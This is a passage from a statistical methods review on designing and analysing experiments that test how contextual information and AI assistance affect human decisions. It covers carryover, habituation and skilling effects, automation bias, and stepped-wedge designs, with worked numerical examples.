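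One condition can also affect the next through what Greenwald calls *sensitisation*. People who see a condition change may notice what the researchers are testing and respond to that. A participant who gets a new chart halfway through might guess that it is supposed to help, and study it harder than someone who had it from the start.

### Comparing only the first halves

Nobody has carried anything over in the first half, so comparing the two groups there gives the correct difference of 70 − 60 = 10 points. But this uses only half the data. The researchers also can no longer compare each person with themselves, so differences in skill between the groups add to the error.

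Shi and Ye give a formula for the total cost when there is no carryover and scores vary equally in both halves:

people needed with counterbalancing / people needed with separate groups = (1 − ρ) / 2

Here ρ is the correlation between people's scores in the two halves. Suppose each half has 20 cases and people get about 70% right. Luck alone then gives scores a standard deviation of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 20) = 0.102, or about 10 percentage points. If people's underlying skill also has a standard deviation of 10 points, ρ is 100 / (100 + 100) = 0.5, and the counterbalanced comparison needs a quarter as many people as the first-half comparison for the same precision.

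Because of this drawback, the biased comparison can be more accurate in a small study. The table shows each result's typical distance from the true 10 points, combining bias and chance (the root mean square error).

| Total participants | Counterbalanced average | First halves only |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 3.7 points | 4.5 points |
| 100 | 3.3 points | 2.8 points |
| 400 | 3.1 points | 1.4 points |

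The counterbalanced average is typically closer to the truth in studies with fewer than about 67 people. Above that number, the first halves alone usually give the closer estimate, because adding people reduces chance error but not the 3-point bias in the counterbalanced average.

The choice also depends on whether researchers want to know whether context helps or by how much. Shi and Ye show that, when ρ is 0.5, the counterbalanced comparison is better at detecting a benefit as long as carryover removes less than half of it. In the example, carryover removes 3 of the 10 points, so a counterbalanced study would be more likely to find that context helps but would tend to underestimate the gain.

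When Agarwal and colleagues applied this safeguard in the radiology study, using only each radiologist's first condition, the standard error of their estimate for the clinical history roughly quadrupled. The study had four conditions instead of two, so they had to discard even more of their data.

### Why testing for carryover first doesn't help

In 1965, Grizzle proposed a *two-stage procedure* for handling carryover in crossover trials. Researchers first test for carryover, then analyze both periods if they detect none, or only the first period if they detect some.

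The test compares the two groups' averages over both halves. Both groups have worked once with context and once without, and both have had the same practice, so their averages should match if there is no carryover. In the example, the averages are (70 + 74) / 2 = 72% and (60 + 78) / 2 = 69%. Doubling the 3-point gap recovers the 6 points of carryover.

But the same four scores could have arisen without any carryover:

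| | Carryover | Context helps beginners more | One group is more skilled |
|---|---|---|---|
| True effect of context | 10 points | 10 points in the first half, 4 in the second | 7 points |
| Practice without context | 8 points | 14 points | 11 points |
| Other difference | Context-first group keeps 6 points | None | Context-first group starts 3 points better |
| Counterbalanced result of 7 | 3 points too low | Correct average over both halves | Correct |
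| First-half result of 10 | Correct | Correct for beginners only | 3 points too high |

All three columns produce exactly 70%, 74%, 60% and 78%, so no analysis of those four averages can show which column is true. Koner explains that four averages allow only three independent differences. Estimating the effects of condition and period takes two of them, and the remaining one cannot distinguish carryover from any other explanation.

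The test also often misses real carryover. It compares different people, so variation in skill makes it imprecise. With 100 people and the same variation as before, the standard error of the estimated carryover is 4.9 points. Even at the lenient 10% significance level that Grizzle recommended, the test would detect the 6-point carryover only about a third of the time.

The HIV trial, with 247 participants, had the same difficulty. Among those who started with the ring, 55.6% used it consistently, and 44.4% then used the pill consistently. Among those who started with the pill, 48.0% used it consistently, and 52.8% then used the ring consistently. The ring's advantage is 8.0 points across both periods and 7.6 points in the first period alone. The two carryovers seem to differ by only 0.8 points, but the standard error is at least about 9 points, so the trial could easily have missed carryover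 as large as the effect.

Switching to the first period after a positive test for carryover also produces extra false alarms, a problem Freeman exposed in 1989. *Testing Times* (Senn, 2020) illustrates this with 1,000 simulated drug trials, each with 24 patients, no difference between the treatments and no carryover. Any significant treatment difference was therefore a false alarm. Using both periods every time gave 50 false alarms, and using only the first period every time gave 53, close to the 50 expected at the 5% level. Switching according to the carryover test gave 91.

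The carryover test was significant in 99 of these trials. In 48 of those, the first-period comparison then wrongly indicated a treatment effect, a false-alarm rate of nearly 50% in the trials where the procedure was supposed to protect researchers.

This happens because the carryover test and the first-period comparison share data. If one group happens to contain better performers, it scores higher overall, which looks like carryover, and higher in the first period, which looks like a treatment effect. The third column of the table shows the correlation between the two results, √((1 + ρ) / 2), which is 0.92 with Senn's ρ of 0.7. The difference in skill would not have affected the comparison within each person, but the procedure discards that comparison.

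Some researchers still use the method. *A double-blind placebo-controlled cross-over clinical trial of DONepezil In Posterior cortical atrophy*, a drug trial for a form of Alzheimer's disease, found evidence of carryover on a calculation test and analysed only the first period for that outcome. It found none on two other tests and used both periods for those.

Senn argues that researchers should use knowledge of the treatment to judge whether carryover is likely, and that statistical manipulation can't remove it. Drug researchers can often assume that a treatment's carryover is smaller than its immediate effect, but that assumption is less safe for contextual information. A complicated chart might distract people enough to cancel its immediate benefit, yet teach them something useful for later cases. A counterbalanced study would then make the chart look harmful, because it would have no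 effect while on screen but its carryover would improve performance in later trials without it.

### Choosing context for security alerts

In a recent study of cybersecurity alerts, counterbalancing largely protects one comparison from learning effects but not another. In *ContextBuddy*, Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2025) built an assistant that learns which information analysts use to investigate alerts and suggests what to look at for a new one. They trained it on simulated analysts and tested it with 13 people, only one of whom had used an intrusion detection system before.

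Participants had to sort each alert into one of six classes, such as harmless traffic or an attempt to guess passwords. They did this in three conditions, with four alerts in each:

- In the baseline, they saw all the features of the network traffic.
- In the one-time condition, they saw only the features ContextBuddy had selected.
- In the iterative condition, they could switch between all the features, ContextBuddy's selection and their own.

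All three displays compared the alert's features with past data and explained how each feature counted for or against each class, but none recommended a class.

Each set of four alerts contained two that a classifier had labelled correctly, one false alarm, and one attack that it had missed. The table shows how many of the 13 people classified each alert correctly, calculated from the published percentages.

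| Alert | All features | ContextBuddy's selection | Choice of features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack, correctly labelled | 11 | 13 | 13 |
| Harmless, correctly labelled | 12 | 13 | 13 |
| False alarm | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| Missed attack | 11 | 12 | 8 |
| Total accuracy | 34/52 (65.4%) | 45/52 (86.5%) | 34/52 (65.4%) |
| Mean seconds per alert | 187 | 142 | 183 |

The comparison between the first two columns is reasonably sound. Seven people started with all the features and six with ContextBuddy's selection, but even a 10-point practice effect would shift the overall difference by less than one point. The researchers also varied which set of alerts came first. Unless they varied it independently of the order of the displays, each display could always have come with the same alerts, and a difference between the alerts could be mistaken for a difference between the displays.

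Unequal carryover could still affect the size of the difference. People who started with ContextBuddy may have learned which features to look at and used that knowledge later, which would make its benefit look too small. People who started with everything shown may have learned what all the features meant, which would make the benefit look too large. The published averages combine both orders, so they don't show which happened. But carryover alone could create a 21-point gain only if it added about 40 points in one order and nothing in the other, which is hard to believe.

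People were reliably more accurate (p = 0.008) and faster (p = 0.014) with ContextBuddy's selection than with all the features. But seven of the 11 extra correct answers came from false alarms, and each set had only one false alarm, so the accuracy gain might have been much smaller with other alerts.

This comparison also tests selecting context more than adding it. People in the baseline had more information than people in the one-time condition but did worse, which suggests that showing a well-chosen subset can be better than showing everything at once. The comparison provides little evidence about whether people with no context would benefit from getting some.

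No display recommended a class, so people couldn't improve just by accepting a recommendation. But the explanations came close to recommending one because they summarised the evidence for each class. They also changed with the features shown, so ContextBuddy's selection of features may have helped partly by producing explanations that favoured the right class. Always following the evidence in its selections would have given the right class for 75% of the alerts, and people who used them did better than that.

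Unlike the others, the iterative condition always came last. Singh and colleagues did this so that people wouldn't know they could choose features while using the earlier displays. Participants had classified eight alerts by the time they reached it, and whole sessions lasted 90 to 120 minutes. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that fatigue or a change of strategy could have affected the results.

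This condition also always used the same third set of alerts. The researchers had tried to match the sets, but the false alarm in the third one looks harder. The classifier gave its wrong answer a probability of 56% and the right answer 13%. For the false alarms in the other two sets, the probabilities were much closer, at 39% against 38% and 40% against 33%.

That matters because the entire drop in accuracy from 86.5% to 65.4% came from two kinds of alert. Seven fewer people judged the false alarm correctly, and four fewer judged the missed attack correctly. The drop is statistically reliable (p = 0.018), but we can't tell from the p-value how much of it came from letting people choose features and how much came from the alerts being harder or the condition coming last. The identical 65.4% in the first and last columns also doesn't show that letting people choose features cancelled the benefit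 of ContextBuddy's selection.

The times are slightly more informative. People usually get faster with practice, yet participants took 41 seconds longer per alert in the last condition than with ContextBuddy's selection alone. Practice therefore can't explain the slowdown, and may have hidden part of it. The extra time could have come from switching between sets of features, tiredness, or the harder alerts.

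## What is the effect of context when people keep changing?

When people's decisions depend on what they saw on earlier trials, the effect of context depends on those trials too. Context can help people who have always had it, hinder people seeing it for the first time, and leave people worse off once it is removed. Researchers who show or hide it at random on each trial mix these effects. In one simple model of behaviour, they would estimate a gain of 12 percentage points, whereas always showing the information would produce a gain of 18. One design can separate the effects, but it often needs hundreds or thousands of participants.

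### Four effects on one trial

Wang and Baiocchi define four effects by comparing people with different histories on the same trial. In an invented example, people judge 20 cases, and researchers compare their accuracy on the last one.

| History | Trials 1 to 19 | Trial 20 | Accuracy on trial 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | No context | No context | 70% |
| First time | No context | Context | 74% |
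| Always | Context | Context | 78% |
| Removed | Context | No context | 67% |

If Y is the average accuracy on trial t of people with a given history, the effects are:

- The *global effect* compares always having context with never having it: τ = Y(always) − Y(never) = 78 − 70 = +8 points.
- The *immediate effect* compares getting context for the first time on this trial with never having it: δ = Y(first time) − Y(never) = 74 − 70 = +4 points.
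- The *habituation effect* compares long exposure with first exposure: Δ = Y(always) − Y(first time) = 78 − 74 = +4 points.
- The *skilling effect* compares people who have just lost context with people who never had it: λ = Y(removed) − Y(never) = 67 − 70 = −3 points.

The global effect is always the sum of the immediate and habituation effects, because Y(first time) cancels out: (74 − 70) + (78 − 74) = 78 − 70. The skilling effect is separate, and is positive when people remember what they learned from a chart and do better after it disappears, as in the earlier crossover examples.

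Wang and Baiocchi define these effects for showing or hiding a model's recommendation. Applying them to context beside a recommendation that stays on screen extends their work. "Never" then means never getting context, but people still see the recommendation on every trial, so they may still come to trust it, ignore it or learn where it fails. The four effects describe what context adds to those changes.

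The definitions also help to explain why a benefit grows or shrinks during a session. On the first trial nobody has a history, so the global and immediate effects are the same. After that:

change in the global effect = change in the immediate effect + habituation effect

The effect of context can stay nearly constant over repeated trials because two changes offset each other. Suppose context adds 7 points on the first trial and 8 on the twentieth. The immediate effect could have fallen from 7 points to 4, perhaps because practised people need the context less, while habituation added 4. The net change would then be only 1 point (−3 + 4 = +1).

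*What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues, 2026) makes a related point about effects that persist after people stop using AI. A difference between two groups can shrink because the comparison group has changed, even if the effect on the other group hasn't worn off. The paper therefore treats the comparison group's history as part of the *estimand*, the exact quantity a study sets out to estimate.

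### When first impressions point the wrong way

A short experiment can badly mislead when the immediate and habituation effects have opposite signs. Wang and Baiocchi list the possible combinations, two of which would lead to the wrong decision about a display. The numbers here are invented.

| Immediate effect | Habituation effect | Global effect | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | +8 | +5 | The display confuses people at first but helps once they have learned to use it |
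| +5 | −9 | −4 | The display helps at first but ends up making decisions worse |

Someone who tested only people's first exposure would reject a display that becomes helpful with practice and adopt one whose benefit fades. For the first kind, Wang and Baiocchi suggest realistic training before people handle real cases, or a display that is easier to learn. For the second, they suggest regular refresher training, or showing the information only on cases where it is likely to help.

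The signs don't show why people changed. A benefit can fade because people start accepting all of the model's recommendations or because they start ignoring them, and the two problems need different remedies. Wang and Baiocchi recommend interviews to find out which problem occurred.

### What people can do after the help disappears

The skilling effect is relevant to fears that people lose skills when they rely on AI. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment that comes close to measuring it. People solved 11 fraction problems, either alone or with an AI assistant that had the answers. The assistant then disappeared without warning. On the last three problems, people who had lost the assistant got 71% right, compared with 77% for people who had never had it (p = 0.019).

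That is a skilling effect of about −6 points, averaged over three trials. The people without AI had solved 11 problems themselves and may have just had more practice, so the result doesn't prove that anyone lost a skill they once had. The AI also gave people answers, whereas context usually leaves them to work out the answer themselves, so the skilling effect of context could be quite different.

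An earlier experiment in the same paper found a much larger gap, 57% against 74%, but the exclusions probably inflated it. Liu and colleagues removed people who had solved fewer than 3 of the first 12 problems, but people with the assistant could pass this test by copying its answers. This removed 43 of 163 people from the group without AI and only 6 of 191 from the group with it. In the second experiment, they gave the screening test before the AI appeared, and the two groups lost similar shares of people.

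Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues warn that people may perform worse after a tool is removed simply because they have lost a useful tool, so the drop alone does not show that using it harmed them. This warning applies mainly to comparisons of the same people before and after the removal. The skilling effect avoids this problem because neither group has the tool on the trial where researchers compare them.

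Comparisons between people who chose to use AI and people who didn't are also unreliable. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had asked for AI help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 items a minute without it, compared with 3.86 for people who hadn't asked. But people who found the puzzles hard may have been more likely to ask. The researchers also randomly assigned people to a high or low cost per request, and comparing those two groups avoids this problem.

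### Why randomising each trial gives the wrong answer

Randomising whether each trial shows context largely cancels out differences in skill, but it also gives every participant a mixed history, so nobody in the experiment always sees context or never sees it.

Wang and Baiocchi illustrate this with a model of *automation bias*, the tendency to go along with an automated system whether or not it is right. In their model, people agree with a recommendation more often the more recommendations they have already seen:

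chance of agreeing = q + (0.1 × shown) + (0.2 × exposure × shown)

Here q is how often people would reach the model's answer without seeing it. "Shown" is 1 if the recommendation is on screen and 0 if it isn't. "Exposure" is a running average of past trials that runs from 0 for people who have never seen a recommendation towards 1 for people who always have. Its recurrence is:

exposure now = ρ × previous exposure + (1 − ρ) × shown on the previous trial

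A value of ρ near 1 means that habits change slowly. The weights of 0.1 and 0.2 are illustrative.

Suppose the task has two possible answers, the model is right 80% of the time, and people are equally likely to agree with its right and wrong answers. Then:

accuracy = 0.8 × agreement + 0.2 × (1 − agreement) = 0.2 + 0.6 × agreement

If q is 60%, people in a long experiment end up with these results:

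| Past exposure | Recommendation on this trial | Agreement | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Hidden | 60% | 56% |
| None | Shown | 70% | 62% |
| Half of trials | Hidden | 60% | 56% |
| Half of trials | Shown | 80% | 68% |
| All trials | Shown | 90% | 74% |

The long-run global effect is 74 − 56 = 18 points, made up of an immediate effect of 6 and a habituation effect of 12. Researchers who flip a coin on each trial see only the two rows with half exposure, so they estimate 68 − 56 = 12 points. (This equals the habituation effect only by coincidence.) Their estimate is too low because their participants never develop the full habit of following the model.

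The long-run error has a simple formula, where p is the share of trials with a recommendation and μ is the model's accuracy:

error = −(1 − p) × (2μ − 1) × exposure weight = −0.5 × 0.6 × 0.2 = −6 points

Showing the recommendation on 90% of trials would cut the error to 1.2 points, but it would leave few trials without one for comparison.

More trials can increase the error. If habits change slowly (ρ = 0.9) and each person completes 28 trials, the estimate is 10.0 points, but the true global effect is 13.9 points averaged over the session and 17.3 points on the last trial. Using the estimate to predict the effect after the experiment would give a figure more than 7 points too low.

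The error could be even larger for context. Wang and Baiocchi's example assumes that past exposure to a recommendation doesn't affect accuracy when the recommendation is hidden. If remembering a chart raised people's accuracy on trials without it from 56% to 59%, the estimated effect would fall from 12 percentage points to 9, while the global effect would still be 18.

### Exposure can also wear people out or teach them

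Wang and Baiocchi describe two other ways people might change. In *alert fatigue*, which requires outcome feedback, people agree less after each wrong recommendation, even when the next one is right. In *calibrated reliance*, each exposure makes people agree more when the model is right and less when it is wrong.

The table uses the same numbers as before, except that the exposure weight for alert fatigue is −0.2.

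| How people change | Long-run global effect | Estimate from randomising each trial | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automation bias | 18 points | 12 points | 6 too low |
| Alert fatigue | 3.6 points | 4.8 points | 1.2 too high |
| Calibrated reliance | 26 points | 16 points | 10 too low |

The estimate lies between the immediate effect, which is 6 points in all three models, and the global effect. It therefore underestimates the global effect if exposure increases the benefit and overestimates it if exposure reduces the benefit.

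The estimate from randomising each trial can even have the wrong sign. With a stronger alert-fatigue weight of −0.8, the immediate effect is still +6 points, but the global effect is 0.6 × (0.1 − 0.8 × 0.2) = −3.6 points. Randomising each trial halves the number of mistakes people see, which makes the estimate 0.6 × (0.1 − 0.8 × 0.1) = +1.2 points. The result would support a recommendation that eventually makes decisions worse.

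The size of the error depends on the model's accuracy under automation bias and alert fatigue, but not under calibrated reliance. Under automation bias, the error grows as a better-than-chance model becomes more accurate. Under alert fatigue, it peaks when the model is right 75% of the time, because a perfect model causes no fatigue and people lose nothing by ignoring a model at chance level.

Comparing the gain in accuracy with the gain in agreement can help distinguish automation bias from calibrated reliance. Under automation bias, first exposure adds 10 points of agreement and 6 of accuracy, and long exposure adds 30 points of agreement and 18 of accuracy. The ratio of accuracy gain to agreement gain is 0.6 in both cases, so people follow the model more often but no more selectively. Under calibrated reliance, long exposure adds 22 points of agreement and 26 of accuracy, which raises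 the ratio from 0.6 to about 1.2.

Wang and Baiocchi interpret a similar ratio as the average gain on decisions that people change to match the model's recommendation. This assumes that seeing a recommendation never makes anyone reject it. A ratio above 1 is a sign that the assumption is false, because one changed decision can add at most one right answer. In this example, people have also begun to reject wrong recommendations that match the answers they would have given on their own.

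### One judge and 1,891 cases

A court experiment in Wisconsin shows how hard it is to rule out these changes. In *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), Imai, Jiang and colleagues studied a judge who decided whether to release arrested people before trial. The judge received a risk score and a recommendation in even-numbered cases but not in odd-numbered ones. The results, published in a journal in 2023, cover 1,891 first hearings.

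The score made little difference overall. The judge released people on a signed promise to return, with no cash bail, in 74.4% of cases with the score and 74.8% without it. But the analysis assumes *no interference*, meaning that showing the score in one case doesn't affect the judge's decision in another.

Imai and colleagues tested that assumption by checking whether the judge decided differently after a hearing date on which more of the cases had come with a score. They found no reliable sign of a difference (p = 0.71), but warned that the test could probably detect only large effects. It would have an 80% chance of a significant result only if the odds of a harsher decision were about 2.7 times as high after a date when every case had a score as after a date when none did. Such dates would be rare, because with about seven cases per date, the share with a score would typically differ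 from half by only about 19 percentage points.

Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, argue that the test could miss the most important kind of interference. They suggest that a judge who sees a score in only half of cases may pay less attention to it to treat all cases consistently. The judge's behavior would then depend on average exposure, which stays close to half in whatever order the cases arrive. After 400 cases, it would typically be within about 2.5 percentage points of 50%. Comparing one date with the next therefore could not show what the judge would do after seeing a score every time.

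Raji and Liu use two identical judges to show why the method of assignment matters. Suppose the score recommends detention 20 percentage points more often than the judges would on their own. A judge at first follows the score in 30% of disagreements. This rises to 50% for a judge who has seen the score in half of cases and 70% for one who has seen it in all of them.

- If both judges see the score in half of their cases, the estimated effect on detention is 0.5 × 20 = 10 points.
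- If one judge always sees it and the other never does, the estimated effect is 0.7 × 20 = 14 points.

The same number of cases come with a score in both experiments, so the whole difference comes from the judges' exposure.

The error goes the other way if judges have a limited capacity to act on warnings. Suppose a judge follows the score in 50% of disagreements at first, 40% after seeing it in half of cases, and 30% after seeing it in all cases. The first experiment then gives an estimate of 8 points and the second gives 6.

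Raji and Liu also simulated such judges using data from the Wisconsin experiment. Varying how often each judge saw the score changed the estimated effect by up to a factor of ten for non-white women, but hardly at all for white men. Raji and Liu assumed how the judges would react, so the simulation shows how sensitive the results could be, not how the real judge behaved. The original experiment had only one judge, who saw the score about half the time, so we can't tell from its data whether seeing it every time would have mattered.

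### Staggering the start and the end

Estimating all four effects requires some people to start getting the information partway through and others to stop getting it. *Minimax designs for causal effects in temporal experiments with treatment habituation* (Basse, Ding and Toulis, 2019) presents designs for effects that fade with repetition, such as when people begin to ignore promotional emails. Wang and Baiocchi build on this work with a *stepped double wedge* design. The groups in one wedge start getting the information at different times, and those in the other stop at different times. Other groups always or never get it.

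The table shows the design for five trials, with a dot wherever people have context. The last column gives the share of participants in each group according to Wang and Baiocchi's formula (rounding makes the total 101%).

| Group | Trial 1 | Trial 2 | Trial 3 | Trial 4 | Trial 5 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● | 12% |
| Stops at 5 | ● | ● | ● | ● | – | 9% |
| Stops at 4 | ● | ● | ● | – | – | 8% |
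| Stops at 3 | ● | ● | – | – | – | 7% |
| Stops at 2 | ● | – | – | – | – | 7% |
| Starts at 2 | – | ● | ● | ● | ● | 10% |
| Starts at 3 | – | – | ● | ● | ● | 10% |
| Starts at 4 | – | – | – | ● | ● | 11% |
| Starts at 5 | – | – | – | – | ● | 12% |
| Never | – | – | – | – | – | 15% |

The formula is *minimax*, meaning it minimizes the worst-case expected total error across the four effects. The "never" group is the largest because its results go into three of the four estimates.

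Researchers estimate each effect by subtracting one average from another on the same trial. On trial 4, the comparisons are:

| Effect | Average of these groups | Minus the average of these groups |
|---|---|---|
| Global | Always, stops at 5 | Never, starts at 5 |
| Immediate | Starts at 4 | Never, starts at 5 |
| Habituation | Always, stops at 5 | Starts at 4 |
| Skilling | Stops at 4 | Never, starts at 5 |

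Researchers can pool the "stops at 5" group with the "always" group here because both had the same experience up to trial 4. Pooling them works only if people don't know in advance that they will lose the context, since they might otherwise start memorising it. People must also not influence one another. Two doctors on the same ward could easily share what they think of a new display, so researchers may need to assign whole wards or hospitals to each pattern.

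The analysis should also allow the effect to vary with exposure. Researchers have traditionally analysed staggered trials as if the effect were immediate and then stayed constant, which can produce severely misleading estimates when the effect varies with exposure (Lee, Turner and Kenny, 2025, *Analysis of Stepped‐Wedge Cluster Randomized Trials When Treatment Effects Vary*).

A small invented example shows how. Context adds 4 points on first exposure and 12 on the second, and there is no practice effect.

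| Group | Trial 1 | Trial 2 | Trial 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts at trial 2 | 60% | 64% | 72% |
| Starts at trial 3 | 60% | 60% | 64% |

Between trials 1 and 2, the first group starts getting context and gains 4 points more than the second. Between trials 2 and 3, the second group starts getting context but gains 4 points less than the first, whose benefit is still growing. An analysis that adjusts for group and trial but assumes a constant effect averages +4 and −4, so it estimates the effect of context as zero. Wang and Baiocchi avoid this error by never treating a group whose benefit is still growing as if it were unaffected.

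### What the design costs

In the five-trial version of the design, about 83% of participants contribute to the estimate of the global effect on trial 2, but only 27% do on trial 5. Everyone would contribute on every trial if the researchers had instead assigned each person to always or never see context.

The other effects depend on even fewer people. With 100 participants who get about 70% of cases right, the skilling effect on trial 4 is estimated by comparing about 8 people who have just lost context with 27 who have never had it. Its standard error is √(0.21 / 7.6 + 0.21 / 26.9) = 0.19, or 19 percentage points. With 1,000 participants it would still be 6 points, as large as the drop Liu and colleagues found. Averaging over several trials would reduce the error but hide how the effect changes across them.

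Wang and Baiocchi used simulations to find when the double wedge is worth its extra chance error. The table shows roughly how many participants a study needs before the double wedge has a lower typical error than randomising each trial. This is the error in estimating the average global effect, and it includes both bias and chance.

| Size of the exposure weight | Automation bias | Alert fatigue | Calibrated reliance |
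|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3,678 | Not reached in the sizes tested | 1,247 |
| 0.1 | 833 | Not reached in the sizes tested | 260 |
| 0.2 | 175 | 5,827 | Lower at every size tested |

The thresholds depend on the simulation settings, but they are high compared with the sample sizes of real studies, which had a median of 89 participants in Wang and Baiocchi's review. For a study of that size, the biased method would usually give an estimate closer to the true global effect, unless exposure quickly made people much better at judging the model.

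These figures compare the double wedge with only one alternative. Researchers who want just the global effect can assign each person to always or never have context, which avoids this bias and uses everyone's data. Researchers use the double wedge to learn about the other three effects, which neither simpler design can separate without further assumptions about how people change.

### How often studies look for these changes

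Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithm-assisted decisions from 246 papers published between January 2023 and June 2026. Only 51 of the trials (18.6%) dealt with changes in people, by examining whether the effect of the assistance changed with exposure or lingered after the assistance ended. About three-quarters of the 274 trials took place in laboratory or other artificial settings, and participants made a median of 28 decisions each.

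Wang and Baiocchi did not count studies that only adjusted their statistics for repeated measurements of the same person, because that adjustment doesn't show whether people changed.

| How the trials assigned assistance | Number of trials |
|---|---|
| Each person to one condition throughout | 124 |
| Each person to a sequence of conditions | 65 |
| Each decision, or block of decisions, separately | 52 |
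| Whole groups of people, such as hospitals | 11 |
| Everyone first without and then with assistance | 21 |
| Not stated | 1 |

The results of the other 223 trials may still be correct. The 124 that kept each person in one condition can estimate the global effect without bias, although most would not show whether it was growing or fading. The 52 that randomised decisions are most at risk of the error in the worked example, which affects them only if people's behaviour changes with exposure.

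The count of 51 is also approximate. Elicit, an AI research tool, searched for and screened the papers and extracted the data, which one of the researchers then checked. That researcher changed Elicit's answer about repeated exposure for 36 trials, so a second reader might have reached a slightly different total.

### When the model changes too

All four effects rest on the assumption that the model stays the same throughout the experiment. Otherwise, a difference between people's first and twentieth exposure could come from the people, the model or both. The assumption is reasonable for a fixed program that reads X-rays, but often not for an assistant built on a large language model. Wang and Baiocchi point out that such assistants write free text that depends on the user's questions, and may adapt as they gather information about the user.

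Freezing the software during the experiment would prevent updates, but it might not prevent the assistant from adapting to each user. Suppose an assistant adapts to a doctor's preference for short explanations by leaving out details. A doctor using it for the twentieth time would then see different context from one using it for the first time, even on the same case. The habituation effect would combine the doctor's learning with the assistant's adaptation. That combined effect may be what a hospital wants to know before it buys the system, but it wouldn't show whether to retrain the doctors or change the software.

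## How should such a study be planned and analysed?

For most questions about context, the safest plan is to recruit participants over the same period and randomly assign each to a group that always sees the context or one that never does. This takes more people than testing everyone in both conditions, but it prevents them from carrying knowledge from one condition into the other. The study also needs enough cases, because with only 40, even an unlimited number of participants may not show whether context would help on new ones.

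### Matching the design to the question

| Question | Who gets context | Trials to compare | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| How do beginners do when they first see it? | One group always, one never | The first few | Few trials per person, so many people |
| How do practised people do when it arrives? | Everyone starts without it, then half get it | The first few after it arrives | A long wait before the comparison starts |
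| How do people do once they are used to it? | One group always, one never | The last ones | Long sessions |
| How do people do after losing it? | One group loses it, one never had it | Those after the removal | Nobody can know in advance |
| Does it help on individual cases, if little carries over? | Everyone works both ways, in counterbalanced order | All | Bias if carryover is unequal |

Researchers can answer three of these questions with two groups if both groups finish with some trials without the contextual information. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) used a similar follow-up exercise without the AI assistant. Among people with less education, those who had used the assistant did modestly better in the follow-up than those who hadn't. This result reflects short-run performance and doesn't establish that they gained lasting skill.

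A study with four groups can also show what happens when people get context only after practising without it. *Principled analysis of crossover designs* (Jiang and Ding, 2025) describes a two-period design in which each person gets one of the sequences AA, AB, BA or BB. If A is context and B is no context, comparing each of the other groups with BB in the second period gives the effects of having context throughout (AA), losing it after the first period (AB) and getting it only in the second (BA). *Tool and Trainer?* (2025) used the same design to study novices diagnosing lung cancer, who had AI help during training, during later cases, during both or during neither.

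Each comparison then uses only half the participants, so the study needs twice as many people to match the precision of a two-group design. Wang and Baiocchi's double wedge design can also show how the effects change from trial to trial, but it needs even more participants.

Testing the same people with and without contextual information requires stronger assumptions than testing separate groups. Jiang and Ding list two common ones: earlier conditions stop affecting results after a certain number of periods, and the effect is the same in every period. The first can fail if people learn during the study, and the second if they tire.

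### What could an ideal participant achieve?

Before recruiting anyone, researchers should work out how much the context could help someone who used it perfectly. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, argue that a study can't show that people decide badly unless it gives them enough information to identify the best decision. They examined 39 studies that drew conclusions about flaws in people's AI-assisted decisions. Only 10 gave participants enough information in at least one condition.

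Suppose people judge whether loan applicants will repay, and half the applicants are self-employed. A model judges 95% of salaried applicants correctly and 50% of self-employed ones. People working alone judge 70% of each group correctly and can't tell which of their answers are wrong.

| What an ideal participant knows | Salaried | Self-employed | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the overall accuracy of the model and of people | Follows the model: 95% | Follows the model: 50% | 72.5% |
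| Also the model's record on each kind of applicant | Follows the model: 95% | Uses own answer: 70% | 82.5% |

Showing the record can improve performance by at most 10 points here. If the model were right about 65% of self-employed applicants, the maximum gain would be only 2.5 points, and a study would need about 16 times as many people to detect the same share of it.

Hullman and colleagues distinguish four possible reasons why real participants fall short of the ideal. Participants may start with wrong beliefs about how common each outcome is, misread the display, combine the evidence badly, or choose the wrong action given what they believe. Collecting extra responses, such as a probability as well as a decision, can help separate these causes.

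Researchers should also pay participants by the same rule they will use to score them, which only 7 of the 39 studies clearly did throughout. Suppose the analysis counts approving a bad loan as five mistakes, but participants lose no more pay for it than for rejecting a good one. Cautious lending could then make their judgement look better or worse because of a weighting they didn't know about.

### Practice, feedback and ratings

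A practice test can distort the comparison if people take it with their assigned display. Suppose half the participants get 80% of cases right with or without context, and the other half get 60% right without it and 75% with it. The true average effect of context is then 7.5 percentage points. Suppose also that participants must get at least five of six practice cases right to continue.

| | Strong people who pass | Weaker people who pass | Accuracy of everyone | Accuracy of those who pass |
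|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without context | 66% | 23% | 70% | About 75% |
| With context | 66% | 53% | 77.5% | About 78% |

The apparent benefit falls to 3 points because context helped weaker people pass the test. Letting people practise until they pass keeps everyone in the study, but those with the harder display get more practice. A fixed number of practice trials avoids both problems, although some people will still be learning when the main trials begin. If a test is necessary, everyone should take it on the same display before the researchers assign them to groups.

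Fixed-time blocks can also give people unequal practice. In *Code-Grounded Agentic Explanations for Static Analysis Vulnerability Findings* (2026), participants judged security warnings about program code in 15-minute blocks. They judged more warnings in the second block, and the paper reports that an effect of the block itself can't be ruled out.

Outcome feedback during the main trials makes sense if people would get it at work. Otherwise it may train them faster than the job would, and participants who aren't shown the contextual information may learn for themselves where the model fails. Hullman and colleagues warn that feedback can also contradict the instructions if researchers quote the model's accuracy from earlier tests and then use cases on which its accuracy is different.

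Questions about personality or general trust in technology should be asked before the first condition. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026) asked such questions at the start of each student's session without AI, but about half the students had already completed the session with AI. Participants should rate the model at the same points in every group, before anyone learns their score.

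### Cases, orders and breaks

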